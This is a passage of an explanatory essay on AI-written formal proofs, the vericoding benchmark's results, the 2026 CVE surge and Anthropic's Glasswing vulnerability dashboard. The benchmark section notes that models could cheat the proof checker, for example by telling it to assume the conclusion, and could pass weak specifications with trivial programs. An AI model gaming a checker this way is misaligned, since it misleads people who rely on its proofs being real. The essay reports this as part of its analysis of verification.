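The proof took 11 of the 13 person-years spent on seL4, and research on the tools took another nine. At the proof's rate, verifying a system of ten million lines would take 11,000 person-years, and a 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. The quadcopter's 80,000 lines were ready in 16 months because most of them needed only weaker properties such as memory safety, which a special programming language helped to guarantee.

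Fisher and colleagues therefore advise against verifying everything. They also advise against verifying existing code, since it is easier to write a program and its proof together. That advice is hard to follow for infrastructure, which consists almost entirely of existing code, so they suggest running the old software on top of a verified kernel, as they did with the camera application.

### How vericoding counts a success

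AI could change these costs by writing the proofs. Tegmark's figure of 82% for Dafny comes from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested nine language models on those that passed quality checks.

One task is to add two binary numbers, the same problem that Michaud and colleagues had verified by hand. The specification says that the inputs are lists of 0s and 1s, and that the result must be another such list whose value is the sum of theirs. It doesn't mention carrying. The model has to supply both a program and a proof, as follows:

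1. The model fills in the gaps in a file that contains the specification.
2. A script rejects common ways of cheating, such as a command that tells the checker to assume the conclusion.
3. The proof checker for the language examines the file.
4. If either check fails, the model sees the error messages and tries again, with five attempts in all for most tasks.

The well-known percentages count a task as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it. The best single model did noticeably worse:

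| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The 82% is the combined success rate of nine models with five attempts each, or up to 45 attempts per task. This is a reasonable way to look for proofs, since the checker rejects the failures and only one attempt has to work, but a team running fewer models may solve fewer tasks.

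The Rust figure is probably a better guide to real software than the Dafny one, because a proof in Verus has to deal with overflow, the error that Bentley's proof of binary search missed. Whole numbers in Dafny have no upper limit, so they cannot overflow. The benchmark also includes 62 tasks based on the large-number arithmetic used in cryptography, where hardening matters a great deal. Even with ten attempts each, the nine models together solved only 48% of these tasks in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Rust.

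All these results are from 2025. The models have improved since, and they were already improving quickly then. On an older set of problems, where the model is given a Dafny program and only has to help the verifier prove it correct, the best single model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only ascending order, just as a program that always returned 0 satisfied the weak specification for absolute value.

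Bursuc and colleagues did not let the models edit a specification, so a model could not replace the required result with "true", for example. But if a specification was already weak, a trivial program still counted as correct. They inspected five successes by hand for each language and source of problems. About 9% of the specifications in this sample were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. So in nearly a quarter of these cases, the model had proved something other than what the original problem required.

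Loose specifications can also inflate models' scores. Bursuc and colleagues reported one set of 4,006 Lean tasks separately because its specifications allowed more trivial solutions. The models together solved 42% of that set, compared with 27% of the other Lean tasks, though the problems may have been easier in other ways.

### From exercises to software in use

Most of the benchmark's tasks require a single function, and a typical solution is under 100 lines long. Models succeed less often as programs get longer. Real projects also have many interdependent parts, and research is moving toward such projects. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (May 2026) uses the vericoding benchmark alongside Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete or repair Lean proofs within a larger code repository.

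In Anthropic's October 2026 result, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This is more relevant to hardening than any benchmark score, and it suggests that AI has made the HACMS advice to leave existing code alone at least partly out of date. However, selected security properties are a smaller target than full correctness, so the 123 libraries are not directly comparable to the 11 person-years for seL4.

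Finding proofs is clearly getting easier, but there is much less evidence that writing good specifications is. Even in the benchmark, where the specification comes with the task, people had to read the results by hand to find which were too weak.

### A hundred thousand recorded flaws

Most software has no proof of security, so its defenders look for flaws and repair them one at a time. The standard public list of known flaws is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

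Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the entries to AI-assisted searching. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes: organisations that assign CVE numbers have been clearing their backlogs, there is more software, and many open-source projects are getting sustained attention for the first time. The count is therefore a better measure of search effort than of software quality.

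According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and this share has stayed steady. If that share applied in both years, the number of exploited flaws rose from about 670 to about 1,400 as the number of recorded flaws roughly doubled.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's count of exploited flaws is about a tenth of what VulnCheck's share implies, so the two must define exploitation differently.

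So far, the flaws that AI finds seem less useful to attackers than the average flaw. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI currently helps research more than exploitation. Attackers have exploited two of the 442 CVE entries that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, compared with about six at the usual rate. Perhaps the fixes came in time or the flaws were obscure. The figures also include only detected attacks.

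### 217 fixes or 629

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Outsiders can't see what companies repair privately in their own products, but Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard for the open-source part. On 2 November it showed:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
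| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, the people who look after each project | 5,087 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, some of which may be false alarms. The confirmed flaws make up 94.2% of those reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

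Press coverage used a lower number of fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives 217, citing VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared 217 with 629 and found that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The 629 also includes fixes from maintainers who never replied to the report, so it is the better estimate of how many flaws have been fixed.

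Even by the higher count, fixes are falling behind reports. On 22 May the dashboard listed 1,596 reports and 97 fixes (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Since then the number of reported flaws without a fix has grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers released roughly 100 fixes a month over that period, and at that rate the backlog would take nearly four years to clear. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since many of the reports are recent and fixes take time.

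Human review is the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000. The new service sends findings straight to projects that ask for them, so the maintainers do the checking. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

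As Cornelißen points out, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has some interest in unflattering comparisons. Cornelißen also runs a small scanning service, which checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 findings it has reported. This suggests that checking makes reports much more likely to lead to a fix, but it also limits how many anyone can send.

### Finding, patching and proving absence

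One of the flaws on Anthropic's list was in nginx, a popular web server. Under certain settings, a request with a short header could make the server write outside the memory set aside for it. Finding such a flaw protects a server only once nginx releases a patched version and the server's owner installs it, and other flaws may remain. A proof that nginx is memory safe would rule out all errors of this kind in the code it covers, including those nobody has looked for.

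About two thirds of the CVE records on the dashboard are memory errors of this general kind, which the HACMS researchers had ruled out on the quadcopter. A proof of memory safety would not rule out most of the others. For example, one flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL let an attacker forge a digital certificate for any website. Ruling out that flaw requires a specification of what counts as a valid certificate and a proof that the library accepts only valid ones.

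Developers can also remove code they don't need. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Claude looked for ways to reduce what attackers can reach in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called reducing the attack surface "the one thing that reliably works". Deleting a feature removes all its flaws, known and unknown, and doesn't require a specification, but somebody may have been using the feature.

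### When the patch does the damage

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the patched version of a program with the old one, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Greig reports that Google attributes the rise in exploitation in 2026 to such attacks on known flaws, rather than to a surge in flaws unknown to the software's makers. AI tools can speed up the comparison between versions.

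Defenders are under pressure to move faster as a result. In November, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that from January 2027 it will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes serious flaws. Anthropic reasons that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it won't stay secret for three months. It will agree separate deadlines for flaws that can't be fixed so quickly, including some in critical infrastructure.

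Rushing out updates can also cause harm. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disrupted 8.5 million devices, including those of airlines, hospitals and emergency services, though no attacker was involved. Bursuc and colleagues cite the incident as a reason to want verified code.

Suppose one update in 200 would stop a hospital's systems from working, and a week of testing catches four out of five of these. Testing then lowers the risk from 0.5% to 0.1% per update. If an attack and an outage would do equal harm, the hospital should test first only if the chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw during that week is below 0.4%. When attackers need only hours to exploit a published patch, the hospital may do better to install it at once and accept more outages. With 50 untested updates a year, the chance of at least one outage is 22%, and with 100 it is 39%.

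Owners can reduce this risk by being selective about which flaws they patch, since attackers exploit just over 1 in 100 recorded flaws. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends prioritizing flaws by evidence of exploitation, exposure to attack and effect on the business. Verified components should also need fewer emergency patches, although engineers have to update the proofs whenever they change the code.

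### Whether AI favours the defender

For small new components with a clear function, the evidence supports the claim that AI favours defence. HACMS showed that proofs can keep out skilled attackers who know everything about the design, and AI is taking over much of the work that made such proofs expensive. For the much larger body of old software, AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. This looks like the early part of the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which more effort on both sides helps attackers at first.

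Defenders who control their own code are in a better position than volunteers with a backlog of bug reports. APNIC notes that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used AI to find and fix hundreds of flaws in a single release cycle. A water company can't do the same if it depends on a supplier's old control software.

The totals for 2026 don't show how many flaws remain. Anthropic says that different searchers are finding the same flaws more often, and a published figure for this overlap would make it possible to estimate the number remaining. If two independent searches of a program each find 100 flaws and 20 are the same, the second search has found a fifth of the flaws found by the first. It has probably found about a fifth of all the flaws in the program, so the total is roughly 500. AI models with similar training will tend to find the same flaws, so the true total would probably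 be higher. Repeating the estimate each year would show whether defenders are substantially reducing the number of flaws left to fix.

Defenders also need to know how many machines get each fix and how soon. The dashboard counts a flaw as fixed when the maintainers release a patch, even if nobody has installed it. For proofs, the missing figure is the full cost per line with AI, including the hours people spend writing and checking specifications.

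The most useful experiment would be to repeat the HACMS test with a current AI model as the red team. The quadcopter's code is public, so the model could start with the same knowledge as the human attackers. It could also search for much longer than six weeks.
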